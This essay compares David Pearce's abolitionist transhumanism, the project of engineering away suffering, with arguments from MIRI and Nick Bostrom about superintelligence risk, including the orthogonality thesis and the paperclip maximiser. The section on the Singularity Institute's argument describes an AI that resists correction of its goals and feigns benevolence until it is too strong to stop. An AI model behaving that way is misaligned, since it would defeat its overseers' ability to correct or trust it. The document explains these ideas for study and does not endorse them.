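# Abolitionist transhumanism and the expectation that superintelligence would end suffering

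## Background: abolishing suffering and the idea of superintelligence

Transhumanists use the word "abolitionism" for the view that technology should end all involuntary suffering, in humans and in other animals. Transhumanists in general want to use science to overcome the present limits of human biology, and abolitionists think the capacity to feel bad is the limit most worth removing. The British philosopher David Pearce set out the view in 1995 in an internet manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*.

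In 2000 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others from the same circles founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its researchers studied the risk from superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, and argued that such a mind could easily wipe out humanity unless its makers had designed its goals with great care. Pearce wanted superintelligence as well as happiness, and hoped that our very intelligent descendants would find cruelty to animals as abhorrent as we find cruelty to children. His hope conflicts only in part with the researchers' warning.

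### What abolitionists want

Pearce summarised the case in *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), a set of talks from that year published on his website, HedWeb. He wants to end every kind of unpleasant experience, psychological as well as physical, in any creature that can have one. His programme therefore extends well beyond medicine to include replacing animal farming with meat grown from cells, giving wild animals contraception, and eventually rewriting the vertebrate genome.

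Pearce wants to change genes because he thinks each person's hedonic tone, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant their experience feels, fluctuates around a hedonic set-point. This is a partly inherited level of well-being to which the person tends to return after good or bad events. He cites twin studies as evidence that it is inherited, and research suggesting that people paralysed in accidents are typically about as happy six months later as they were before. If he is right, wealth and political reform make people happier only for a while. He argues that even the transhumanist goals of eternal youth, unlimited wealth and superintelligence would not make life feel much better on average than it felt to hunter-gatherers, unless somebody also altered the brain's reward pathways. He admits that this is hard to prove without better brain scanning and relies instead on suicide rates, which are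 a crude guide to how most people feel.

On this view, evolution explains the set-point. In *Abolitionist Bioethics*, Pearce told the journalist Manon Verchot (2014) that discontent spread because it helped genes copy themselves. Natural selection favours traits that have this effect, whether or not they make us happy.

Pearce considers three ways of changing the biology. The first is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres through electrodes, which he says is as rewarding after two days as after two minutes. He sets it aside for the foreseeable future because wireheads would not want to raise children, and because uniform bliss carries no information about the world. Well-designed drugs might do better, but he doubts that anyone would want to medicate every child from birth. He therefore turns to genetic engineering, taking as his model the small minority of people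 who are exceedingly happy by temperament and yet energetic and responsive to events.

If everyone had a strengthened form of such a constitution, people could be guided by differences between degrees of well-being, which Pearce calls gradients of bliss, with no pain at all. Resting a hand on a hot stove would feel less wonderful than resting it elsewhere, and the drop would be the signal to move it. He argues that a mind needs sensitivity to differences, not any particular absolute level of well-being. That seems right, but it does not establish that a mild dip would make someone move their hand as fast as agony does.

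When people find the idea of abolishing suffering absurd, abolitionists can point to anaesthesia. In 1847 *The New York Journal of Medicine* published the opinion that pain was vital to surgery. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, Pearce suggests that the belief that emotional pain is necessary may one day sound just as quaint.

### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

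The classic account of how superintelligence might arise comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, takes Good's paper as its starting point.

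Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". People often leave out the rest of the sentence, which, as quoted in Bookmate's extract from a later book by Nick Bostrom, adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. But Good also wrote, in a line quoted on organism.earth, that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

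The worry about goals predates the 1965 paper. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (written as lukeprog, 2012) quotes Good saying in 1959 that the explosion could lead to utopia or to extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good imagined unconscious machines carrying on after humanity had died out. He gave that world a value of zero and preferred it to societies where a few live in pomp and most in misery, which he gave a negative value. So the idea that a world without feeling might be better than a world full of suffering was in the AI literature before either movement existed.

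Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as an explicit series of steps. Humans will build AI of roughly human level, this will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that AI will lead to superintelligence, which he describes as being as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. A war or a deliberate decision to stop could interrupt this progression. Chalmers also assumes that one can measure intelligence and compare it between very different systems, which he acknowledges some people would deny.

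A superintelligence could be biological or a machine. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay by the science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, helped to spread the name "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman minds. Vinge expected them within thirty years and listed four routes to them. Three depended largely on better computer hardware, and the fourth on improving the human brain biologically. Pearce's superintelligent beings are mostly biological, human descendants with edited genomes and a greater capacity for empathy, whereas the Institute's researchers mostly had in mind a machine programmed from scratch. A sound prediction about these descendants may therefore not apply to such a machine.

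### The Singularity Institute's argument

MIRI's argument starts with how powerful an AI could become. Once an AI is better than its makers at designing AI, it can improve itself, and the improved version can do the same again. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* defines the intelligence explosion by this feedback loop. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) grant that returns might diminish as the AI uses up the easy improvements, but they still expect its abilities to grow quickly. They think software is the bottleneck, so by the time somebody writes the right program, there may be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it.

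What the machine does with its power depends on its goals, which come from its design. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) defends this claim by separating intelligence from traits people tend to associate with it, such as honesty and carefulness. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may turn out more moral than humans, citing the fact that criminality in humans falls as IQ rises. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human brains and societies that might explain Hall's correlation. They define a machine's intelligence as its ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments, so a machine could be fully intelligent in this sense and still be unmoved by moral argument.

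The argument continues that most goals leave no room for human welfare. People need energy and matter to stay alive, and so does almost any other large project. A machine that harvested all the available energy for its own purposes would kill everyone as a side effect, even if it hated no one. Getting the goals nearly right may not help either. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not connect you to someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

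The goal "end suffering" can itself go wrong in this way. Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that a machine with the final goal of minimising human suffering would find a way to kill everyone painlessly, since no humans means no human suffering. A machine that maximised pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single blissful experience. Pearce, by contrast, wants people to be alive and active and able to keep most of their present preferences, so a programmer would have to include all of that in the machine's goals as well.

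The programmer would have to give the machine good goals in advance, because a machine has reason to protect the goals it already has. In the Institute's illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want anyone killed. A machine with bad goals would resist correction for the same reason, and might pretend to be benevolent until it was too strong to stop. Good goals should be just as stable. The Institute therefore proposed "Friendly AI", a machine with benevolent motives that survive its self-improvement.

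### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce, gave the premise about goals its standard form. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants can vary independently, so almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals.

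His best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He had already used it in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example would work equally well if the goal were to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The machine may be brilliant at physics or persuasion, but it uses those abilities only to make paperclips, without questioning whether paperclips are worth making.

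Bostrom compares the thesis with David Hume's theory of motivation. Hume thought that beliefs alone, even beliefs about what it would be good to do, cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, this answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at certain moral beliefs, which would then change what it does. But Bostrom's thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, a strong enough standing desire might override them, or a mind might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Bostrom argues that even if there are objective moral facts that move every fully rational agent who grasps them, a machine could lack the faculty for grasping them and still be superb at achieving its goals. In debates on the forum LessWrong in 2012 and 2013, the main disagreement was over whether a machine could be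 that capable without understanding what is bad about pain.

The opposing position in that dispute was convergence, the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds tend towards the same values, among them ending suffering. (Bostrom's "instrumental convergence" is something else: agents with very different final goals will want some of the same means, such as their own survival.)

The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, and Bostrom allows some exceptions even there. For instance, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis does not establish how likely anyone is to build a paperclip maximiser. The Institute therefore needed a further premise, that ordinary engineering is likely to miss the narrow range of goals humans could live with.

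### Three claims about intelligence and suffering

"Advanced intelligence will end suffering" can mean several things. The means claim is that advanced science and intelligence will make it possible to abolish suffering. The choice claim is that highly intelligent descendants of humans will choose to abolish it. The machine claim is that an artificial superintelligence would abolish suffering whatever goals its makers gave it.

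Each of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose that the only possible means of ending suffering is a gene therapy that keeps every experience above the level of suffering. If laboratories perfect the therapy, but people refuse it because they think grief makes them who they are, and a superintelligent machine keeps making paperclips, only the means claim is true. If people resolve to treat every living thing, but the therapy never works and the machine still makes paperclips, only the choice claim is true. Only the machine claim is true if nobody finds the therapy, hardly anyone wants it and nobody builds a superintelligent machine, but any such machine would have dropped its assigned goal, discovered the therapy and distributed it. This last case is possible because the machine claim is conditional. If somebody does build the machine and the machine claim is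 true, the means claim is also true.

The Institute could accept the means claim. Its researchers drew on the work of Bostrom, who listed "unnecessary suffering of all kinds" among the things that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could eliminate, in the same paper as his paperclip example. They could also agree with the choice claim, that our descendants would choose well, but add that a badly designed machine would leave us without descendants.

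Only the machine claim contradicts the Institute directly, because it makes the designers' choice of goals irrelevant to the outcome. It is also very strong, because a single possible paperclip maximiser would refute it. A softer version, that superintelligent machines would probably come to oppose suffering, is compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it but conflicts with the Institute's view of what engineers are likely to build. Pearce relied on neither version in 2007. He called the idea that superintelligence entails "superempathy" controversial, and argued from the weaker assumption that most people will prevent suffering when doing so requires almost no sacrifice.

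### Timeline, 1995 to 2013

- 1995: Pearce publishes *The Hedonistic Imperative*.
- 1998: Pearce and Bostrom found the World Transhumanist Association.
- 2000: Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute.
- 2003: Bostrom uses the paperclip example in his paper on the ethics of advanced AI.
- 2012: Bostrom publishes the orthogonality thesis in May. The collection *Singularity Hypotheses* includes chapters by Pearce and by Muehlhauser and Helm.
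- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI, and on 5 May publishes its argument as five theses.

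## The Hedonistic Imperative, 1995

Mancini (1990) proposed engineering pain out of the living world before Pearce did. *Riley-Day Syndrome, brain stimulation and the genetic engineering of a world* began with a rare inherited disorder that leaves people with little or no ability to feel pain, and considered two ways to eliminate pain. Mancini thought genetic engineering would take centuries at least, but that a "brain pacemaker", which would stimulate sites deep in the brain from outside the skull, might be ready within a few years. He therefore wanted researchers to concentrate on the pacemaker. He also expected that people would one day be able to change their bodies and minds at will, adjusting intelligence as they would height or hair colour, with an IQ of 160 one day and 200 the next.

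Pearce does not seem to have drawn on Mancini. In a later addition to the manifesto, he said he knew of only two antecedents, the drugged calm of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and the idea of a machine for endless pleasure. He also reversed Mancini's priorities, treating genetic change as the lasting solution and brain stimulation as a secondary option.

The manifesto has chapters on how to abolish suffering, why, and when, followed by replies to objections and a short conclusion. A prefatory note to the full text on HedWeb gives 1995 as the date of everything except the replies, but some of the wording must be newer. Chapter Three mentions our "30,000 plus genes", a count from after the first drafts of the human genome in 2001, yet it also includes a prediction that scientists will finish mapping the genome "within the next few years". The opening paragraph of the full text has the phrase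 "gradients of well-being", which is missing from another copy of the introduction on HedWeb. The overall argument probably dates from 1995, but a single phrase is weak evidence of what Pearce thought then.

### The biological programme

Pearce announces three stages in order of difficulty but never numbers them. His discussion moves from human moods to the suffering of other animals, and then to kinds of mind that nobody can yet imagine. He calls the blueprint a "cartoonish prototype" and asks readers not to reject the goal just because he has some of the details wrong.

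In humans, the target is the feedback in the brain that maintains the set-point. Recreational drugs set off this feedback, so the high soon gives way to a low. Pearce found a better clue in an American tuberculosis sanatorium of the early 1950s, where doctors gave patients iproniazid. Within weeks many of them felt exceptionally happy, although most had not been depressed, and they stayed that way without ever larger doses. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, serotonin and related chemical messengers in the brain. Pearce infers that chemistry can lift mood lastingly. But the episode is weak evidence for a programme covering the whole species. The patients were recovering from a dangerous illness, though Pearce doubts that this explains their euphoria, and he concedes that most antidepressants since then have only modestly outperformed a placebo.

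Pearce would start with the mesolimbic dopamine system, a network of brain cells central to pleasure and motivation. Genetic engineers would multiply these cells and weaken the inhibition on them. He calls a hundredfold increase in the capacity for well-being a "modest" first step. Because he links excess dopamine to schizophrenia and to the psychosis of crack addicts, he would boost serotonin as well. His model is the love and trust that people feel on MDMA (ecstasy), which he attributes mainly to a massive release of serotonin.

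Until gene therapy is ready, people would have to rely on drugs, and Pearce wants these to work slowly. Nicotine takes effect about seven seconds after a smoker inhales, and Pearce blames this speed for the addiction, since the high itself is slight. He suggests that crack would cause far less trouble if it took ten days to work. Later, parents would choose genes that give their children set-points above the best moods anyone has today, and nobody would need the drugs.

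Pearce then extends the programme to other animals, because they undergo most of the world's suffering. He expects biotechnology to produce meat without animals within about a century, at least as tasty as ordinary meat and cheap enough for everyone. He thinks the moral case for animals will persuade most people only after that happens. His forecast about meat does not require anyone to become wiser or kinder, and he expects it to come true even if all his others fail. Wild herbivores would live in managed habitats, and people would stop breeding lions, domestic cats and other predators. Genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules, would then remove unpleasant experience from every remaining species.

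Pearce suggests that once suffering has gone, brains could grow larger, since artificial wombs would remove the size limit set by the birth canal. Most cells in the cortex have no capacity for pleasure of their own, so engineers might give them the chemistry of the pleasure cells, an idea he calls "hedonic democracy". He admits that this is guesswork. The only thing he predicts about the far future with "any semblance of confidence" is that unpleasant experience will disappear.

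### Motivated well-being instead of the lever

A rat with an electrode in its reward system will press a lever to stimulate itself for days, ignoring food, sleep and sex. Pearce concludes that people don't need to feel bad to appreciate feeling good. But he does not want people to live like the rat. He points out that raising dopamine makes animals pursue more goals and work harder at them. He distinguishes the bliss of being satisfied from the euphoria of eagerly pursuing something, and expects our descendants to mainly feel the second. They would still make music, fall in love and take on difficult projects.

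This argument assumes a link between motivation and pleasure that may not exist. A smoker can crave a cigarette but hardly enjoy it. In a later reply, Pearce associates dopamine with "wanting" and the brain's opioids with "liking", and accepts that the connection between stronger motivation and greater well-being may be an accident of evolution. Evidence that dopamine makes people energetic therefore doesn't yet show that energetic people could feel blissful all the time.

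Pearce calls wireheading a legitimate choice in utilitarian terms, and a population of wireheads looked after by robots would contain no suffering. His main objection in these chapters is that most of us would not want it, because we are "intellectually quite snobbish" and like to feel happy for good reasons. He would let people redesign their brains so that they delight in whatever, on reflection, they wish they cared about.

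### The date of the last pain

In the introduction, Pearce forecasts that the biological basis of suffering will be gone within "the next thousand years or so", or by about the year 3000. In Chapter One he predicts that the last unpleasant experience on Earth, perhaps a minor pain in some obscure sea creature, will happen at an exactly dateable moment well before the end of the fourth millennium. That allows almost a thousand years more than the introduction does. He adds that abolition by the end of the third millennium may be technically feasible but is unlikely in practice. An abstract on HedWeb has the same prediction with the earlier deadline, "probably well before the end of the third millennium". Pearce admits that his time-scales are rough, and regards the dates as a minor detail in the history of life, though vitally important to the people alive around the transition.

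Pearce presents his prediction of a last pain as one of his few potentially falsifiable ones. Checking it would require a reliable test for unpleasant experience in every species, which nobody has. He also compares the project with the eradication of smallpox. But smallpox was a single virus that infected only humans and did nothing useful for them, so doctors could eradicate it without replacing it. Pain protects bodies from damage, so Pearce's engineers would have to give each species a substitute that works as well.

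### The argument from what people already want

Pearce gives a practical argument for the programme before he gives an ethical one. Its premises are these:

1. People spend much of their lives trying to feel happy or to avoid feeling unhappy, whether or not they would describe it that way.
2. What they are after is a type of brain state. The job, the marriage or the lottery win appeals to them because they associate it with that state.
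3. Because of the set-point, changing their circumstances does not keep them in that state for long.
4. Changing their biology would.
5. It is rational to use the means that achieves one's end.

People should therefore adopt the biological programme unless there is a moral reason not to. Pearce calls the usual strategy of rearranging the outside world "Peripheralism" and thinks humanity has tried it long enough to know that it fails.

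Pearce's main evidence that people seek pleasant states is introspection. He reports never having caught himself choosing an option when the thought of the alternative was clearly more satisfying, and he assumes that other people are built the same way. Even someone who dies for their country may do so because the image of dying for others satisfies them more than the image of living on. Pearce admits that this argument looks "extremely weak", but says it need not hold for every action, since a goal people pursue only some of the time is still worth pursuing efficiently.

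That concession leaves a gap between the first two premises. Suppose a mother sits up all night with a sick child, and the thought of the child's recovery pleases her more than any other thought. Her goal is still the recovery. A pill that made her feel just as pleased while the child got worse would not give her what she wants. Pearce may be right that pleasant thoughts move people to act, but it does not follow that they aim at pleasant feelings.

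The argument is also limited, because at best it gives people a reason to make themselves and those they care about happy. It gives a meat-eater no reason to spare a pig, let alone to rescue a mollusc. To justify abolishing all suffering, Pearce needs an ethical argument as well.

### The negative utilitarian argument

Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness and suffering they produce. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who thinks that morality, strictly speaking, is only about reducing suffering. Making happy people happier may be worth doing, but it is not a moral duty. His argument runs roughly as follows:

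1. Actions have distinctively moral value only if they tend to reduce suffering.
2. Suffering matters according to how bad it is, whatever the species or intelligence of the creature that feels it.
3. Our present biology will go on producing suffering under any political or economic system.
4. Biotechnology can replace that biology.

So people have a duty to replace it.

The first premise is the most controversial. Pearce appeals to extreme cases, writing that no amount of happiness enjoyed by some creatures can justify the horrors of Auschwitz. He also argues that people in an ordinary mood underestimate agony, because extreme pain is hard to remember once it has passed. But if mood limits what we can remember, people in despair will also underestimate joy. Pearce says in his conclusion that there seems to be no neutral mood from which to judge all the others.

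Pearce accepts the alarming consequence that destroying the world would be obligatory if it were possible and were the only way to end suffering. His premises apparently also imply that a strict negative utilitarian should choose destruction even if genetic engineering could end suffering too. Genetic engineering would leave centuries of pain in place while the work went on, whereas a painless end to all life would prevent it. Muehlhauser and Helm's machine, told to minimise human suffering, reaches the same answer. Pearce does not discuss the choice between destruction and genetic engineering in the 1995 chapters.

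Instead he emphasises what negative utilitarians and ordinary utilitarians have in common. He thinks the most effective way to prevent misery is to fill minds with well-being, so both groups should support the same programme. He did not give up negative utilitarianism, and in a 2025 interview on HedWeb William Joy still introduced him as a "lexical" negative utilitarian, one who puts the relief of suffering before any gain in happiness.

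### Value as a kind of experience

Pearce rejects the objection that science finds no values in the world and that his position therefore only expresses his preferences. He compares value to the colour red. People see red in dreams, or when a surgeon stimulates the right part of the brain, so the redness they experience is a feature of brain states. Brains are part of nature, so it is an objective fact that the world contains experiences of red. In his view, some experiences similarly feel valuable to the person having them, this quality belongs to the underlying brain state, and a statement about it can be true or false.

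If this is right, engineers can measure value and manufacture more of it once they know which molecular patterns produce it. Pearce accepts that there are counterexamples to equating value with pleasure, but he thinks the two already overlap heavily and expects the match to become almost perfect as the programme advances.

Pearce considers an obvious objection, that Hitler found it valuable to persecute Jews. He replies that nobody perceives the outside world directly. Each brain runs a simulation of its surroundings, and Hitler's contained monsters whose evil he really did experience. In Pearce's view, Hitler's mistake was to locate that evil in actual people, with catastrophic effects on them. The reply is ingenious, but it defends a contested theory of value by asking the reader to accept a theory of perception that is also contested.

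Another objection is that people can value something that is not valuable. Pearce answers that nobody can sensibly ask whether an experience that feels really painful is really painful, and he thinks the same is true of value. This may show that a blissful experience is good for the person who has it, but not that anyone else has a duty to produce more such experiences. Pearce partly concedes the point, calling it "another, and harder, question" whether maximising what people value would maximise what is really valuable. His views are also in some tension, because as a negative utilitarian he gives pleasure no inherent moral value, yet his theory of value counts the ecstasies of our descendants among the most valuable things there could be.

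The theory helps to explain how he could regard the programme as both a duty and a destiny. In the theory, the quality that makes an experience worth having also attracts the minds that have it, so it both gives people a reason to produce more of these experiences and makes it likely that they will try. The prefatory note calls the programme "our natural destiny". The note's present form must be later than 1995, because it cites a work from 2008, but Chapter One already refers to "our neurochemical Manifest Destiny".

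### From "should" to "will"

"Mixing up prediction and prescription is usually a recipe for confusion," Pearce writes at the end of Chapter Two. He does offer separate grounds for his prediction. He lists seven trends that would have to hold if drugs are to carry the project forward before gene therapy is ready:

- People keep using chemicals to improve their moods.
- An informed minority learns to do so safely.
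- Society goes on funding genetic research.
- The war on drugs collapses.
- Doctors treat more and more ordinary unhappiness as illness.
- Virtual reality spreads.
- Secular individualism defeats religious fundamentalism.

If each of these had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all seven would be about 21%. That estimate is too low, because the trends support one another and a thousand years leaves time to recover from setbacks, but it shows how much has to go right.

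In Pearce's account, commercial and personal motives drive the change. A drug company might invent a diagnosis such as "hypo-hedonic disorder", bring another 30 to 40% of the population into its market, and sell them an effective drug. Biotechnology firms would then sell better genes to parents, who want happy children. Nobody would go back, because the new life would feel so much better.

This is a reasonable case for expecting rich societies to buy a good deal of happiness. It does not explain why anyone would end the suffering of marine invertebrates, which cannot buy happiness and have no parents who could buy it for them. To predict the abolition of all suffering, Pearce has to assume that happy people will also go to great trouble for creatures they never see. His forecast about meat gives this assumption only limited support, because it describes people who stop harming animals once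 stopping requires no sacrifice, whereas redesigning an ocean would take enormous effort.

The manifesto is also inconsistent about how certain the outcome is. Pearce writes that suffering "will be eradicated completely", but also that adopting or rejecting the programme is a matter of social policy. In the conclusion he makes progress depend on a government, a foundation or some part of the global elite paying for the research. If people can reject the programme, the prediction needs evidence that they will adopt it.

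### Computers, robots and posthuman minds

The terms "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the chapters that Pearce dates to 1995, but machines and enhanced minds come up often. Apart from a few incidental illustrations, they have the following roles.

| What comes up | What Pearce says about it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Nanorobots with the power of supercomputers | They help to remove the molecular basis of suffering | Tool |
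| Robot servants | They look after people who choose constant bliss | Tool |
| The internet | People use it to buy mood drugs and learn how to make them | Tool |
| Software libraries | They store information about life forms, alongside gene banks | Tool |
| Drugs that sharpen thinking | Students and executives use them to compete, and old people to enjoy life | Tool |
| Virtual reality | It fulfils every wish and still leaves people discontented | Neither; it exposes the limits of changing one's surroundings |
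| Pocket supercomputers for moral sums | Utilitarians would no longer need them once nobody could suffer | Neither |
| Silicon "intellectual mentors" | They teach humans but matter less, because they feel less | Neither |
| Robots that want to dominate us | People wrongly project human emotions onto machines | Neither |
| "Jupiter brains" and merging superminds | They may or may not be possible | Neither |
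| Posthumans | They decide whether unpleasant experience exists | Decision-makers |

Virtual reality gets the longest discussion. Pearce expected it to dominate social and economic life after the first century or two of the new millennium. He answered the objection that lifelike worlds need too much computing power by saying that processing speed was doubling about every two years. But he insisted that software could not shift people's hedonic set-point, so someone with complete control over their surroundings would still get bored and anxious. On this account, computers would help the cause mainly because people who were still unhappy in virtual worlds might finally see that the problem was in their brains.

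The Hedonistic Imperative mentions our future silicon mentors in a single clause, in a discussion of animals. Pearce argues that a creature able to suffer more than humans would matter more than humans, however unintelligent it was. By the same standard, he adds, we should matter more than the machines that will be our intellectual mentors in a few centuries. He expected machines to surpass us intellectually but gave them no part in deciding whether suffering should end.

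His remark about domination is the closest these chapters come to discussing the risk from AI. He thinks that because our ancestors competed for status on the African savannah, people imagine that robots will "feel" superior and "want" to rule. That is a fair criticism of much science fiction, but it does not answer the Singularity Institute's later argument, because a paperclip maximiser would not need to feel superior to people to use up the resources they live on.

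In The Hedonistic Imperative, posthumans are the only advanced minds with any authority. Pearce writes in the introduction that the existence of unpleasant experience will become "purely an issue of (post-)human decision". The abstracts on HedWeb differ on who will carry out the change. In one, "we" can rewrite the vertebrate genome, and in another, "post-humans" will. In these chapters, Pearce argues that posthumans will choose happiness because it feels good, because companies sell it and because parents want it for their children, not because posthumans are intelligent. He asserts the means claim with great confidence, makes a version of the choice claim that depends little on intelligence, and does not make the machine claim.

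### The later replies

Intelligence plays a larger role in Chapter Four, which Pearce expanded over the following years. Simple robots already learn to avoid damage, presumably without feeling anything, and he takes this as evidence that people could do without pain. He grants that the evidence is limited, since today's robots are primitive and some kinds of human judgement may need unpleasant feelings. He also imagines that people might use quantum supercomputers to work out how their genetic choices would affect society.

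In another reply, Pearce responded to Tom Murcko, who had raised the possibility that morality has "attractors", so that most or all sufficiently intelligent beings would discover the right way to behave. Murcko also pointed out that some advanced beings might have quite different goals, and the most advanced would probably get their way. Pearce did not endorse convergence in this reply. He wrote that it "would be nice to think" that rescuing other species from suffering was a universal law, but Murcko had raised the disturbing possibility that it was not. He spent most of the reply doubting that any such aliens were within reach.

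He was more confident about our own descendants. The last reply concerns Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument, which raises the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation run by our descendants. Pearce thought it inconceivable that posthumans would recreate a world with so much agony in it. He argued that as people become more intelligent, they will presumably become better at understanding what it is like to be someone else, and that a failure to do so is "a profound intellectual limitation" as well as a moral one. This is a version of the choice claim based on intelligence, and it needs a further premise, that whoever fully understands another creature's agony will want to stop it. A skilled torturer understands a lot about his victim's pain and uses that knowledge to make it worse. Pearce could answer that the torturer's understanding is incomplete because he does not feel the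 pain himself, but Pearce would then need to explain why a mind could not be brilliant at science and engineering without that kind of understanding.

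## The organised abolitionist movement, 1998 to 2007

Nick Bostrom was a philosophy postgraduate in London when he read *The Hedonistic Imperative* and sent Pearce searching questions about it. They met, Pearce badgered him into getting a website, and Bostrom then proposed an umbrella organisation for transhumanists. Pearce hesitated because, as he recalled in an interview with Vallinder (2011), he doubted whether overcoming suffering was central to what transhumanists wanted. Bostrom persuaded him, and they founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998.

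Pearce had good reason to hesitate. The Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow had founded in 1992, had done the most to bring transhumanists together until then. By 1998 More's statement of its principles had seven headings, and someone could agree with all of them and have no particular view about pain. They were perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking.

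### The Transhumanist Declaration

The founders wanted the Association to serve transhumanists across the political spectrum, so it needed a statement of aims that people with very different priorities could accept. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg et al., 1998) provided one. Its 22 authors included More and Morrow as well as Pearce and Bostrom. Others revised the text over the years, and the board adopted the present wording in March 2009, after the Association had become Humanity+.

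In that wording, transhumanists advocate "the well-being of all sentience", which covers humans, animals and any future artificial minds. Pearce told Vallinder that this commitment dates back to 1998. It was a gain for him because it added animals to the shared programme of a movement that had mostly talked about improving humans.

But it is not a commitment to abolition. A farmer who gives his hens more room is looking after their well-being, but the hens will still feel pain. Elsewhere, the Declaration does "envision the possibility" of overcoming involuntary suffering, along with ageing, cognitive shortcomings and our confinement to Earth, which is a cautious form of the means claim. It also calls for heavy funding to relieve "grave suffering", which would leave the milder kinds alone, and favours letting individuals decide which enhancements to use. It does not predict that anyone will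 end suffering. It includes artificial minds among the beings whose welfare matters, but does not suggest that they would look after anyone else's.

### The Abolitionist Society

In 2002 Pearce, Pablo Stafforini, Sean Henderson and Jaime Savage founded the Abolitionist Society, with Pearce as honorary president, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page *David Pearce*. Pearce also directs BLTC Research, which dates from 1995 and promotes "paradise engineering", his term for raising well-being far above its present limits.

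According to a page of definitions on HedWeb, abolitionists who talk about ending all suffering typically mean involuntary suffering. This qualification fits the Declaration's respect for personal choice, since an adult who wants to keep the capacity for heartbreak may do so. It is less helpful for most of the beings the programme covers. A mouse cannot agree to feel pain or to stop feeling it, and an unborn child cannot agree to the genes its parents pick, so somebody else has to decide for them.

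The same page lists the technologies abolitionists have proposed. One is the computing power of a posthuman civilisation, which would manage whole ecosystems to carry out a plan that people have already chosen.

### What Bostrom expected of superintelligence

The Association's fullest statement of its ideas was the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom (2003) rewrote with contributions from nearly a hundred people. Pearce had commented on the first version, from 1999, and Yudkowsky helped edit the new one. Bostrom described seven currents within transhumanism. One was Pearce's programme, listed under the title of his manifesto. Another was the "singularitarians", who expected the creation of smarter-than-human minds to be a turning point in history. Bostrom, citing Yudkowsky, noted that they insisted such minds should have ethical sensibility.

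In 2003, the hope of ending suffering and the expectation of superintelligence belonged to separate currents. Eight years later, Pearce still thought the currents could resemble "semi-independent solar systems". To learn how many transhumanists agreed with him, we have to look at the Association's membership surveys rather than an entry in a list.

Bostrom's view of happiness was close to Pearce's. One question in the FAQ is whether it would be boring to live forever in a perfect world. Bostrom first suggests that a bored posthuman might need more intelligence. Apes happily do things that people find dull, but people have discovered many more ways to have fun by becoming smarter. If someone is learning and growing but still isn't happy, he continues, the hedonic set-point may be a design flaw, and it may be time to redesign the brain. He finds it hard to imagine a world with superhuman AI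 and mature nanotechnology but no means of controlling the brain circuits behind boredom.

Bostrom developed this claim about means in his paper on the ethics of advanced AI from the same year. He expected a superintelligence to develop "fine-grained control of human mood, emotion, and motivation". He wrote that it could eliminate unnecessary suffering, but only if its makers first gave it philanthropy as its top goal. He argued that its kindness should extend to all humans and probably to many other sentient creatures.

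Bostrom described several ways this could go wrong. The makers might build the machine to serve only themselves, or they might build the paperclip maximiser by mistake. More subtly, the machine might create something that looks desirable now but is a "false utopia", in which things essential to human flourishing are lost for good. He gave no example, but a world of contented wireheads would be an obvious candidate.

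The paper also contains an early answer to the convergence argument. Bostrom accepted that if ethical questions have correct answers that reasoning can reach, a superintelligence would find them more reliably than we do. But he thought its designers would still choose its original motives. A machine could therefore understand why suffering is bad better than any philosopher does and still pursue an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips. He suggested that a machine with good motives could use its moral insight to work out how we would judge an outcome if we were more intelligent and had thought about it for a very long time.

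He still wanted superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as a war fought with nanotechnology. In the FAQ he added that before anyone switched on such a machine, its builders should have to make a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternatives. He had persuaded Pearce that ending suffering was central to transhumanism, but he also held that a carelessly built superintelligence could kill everyone.

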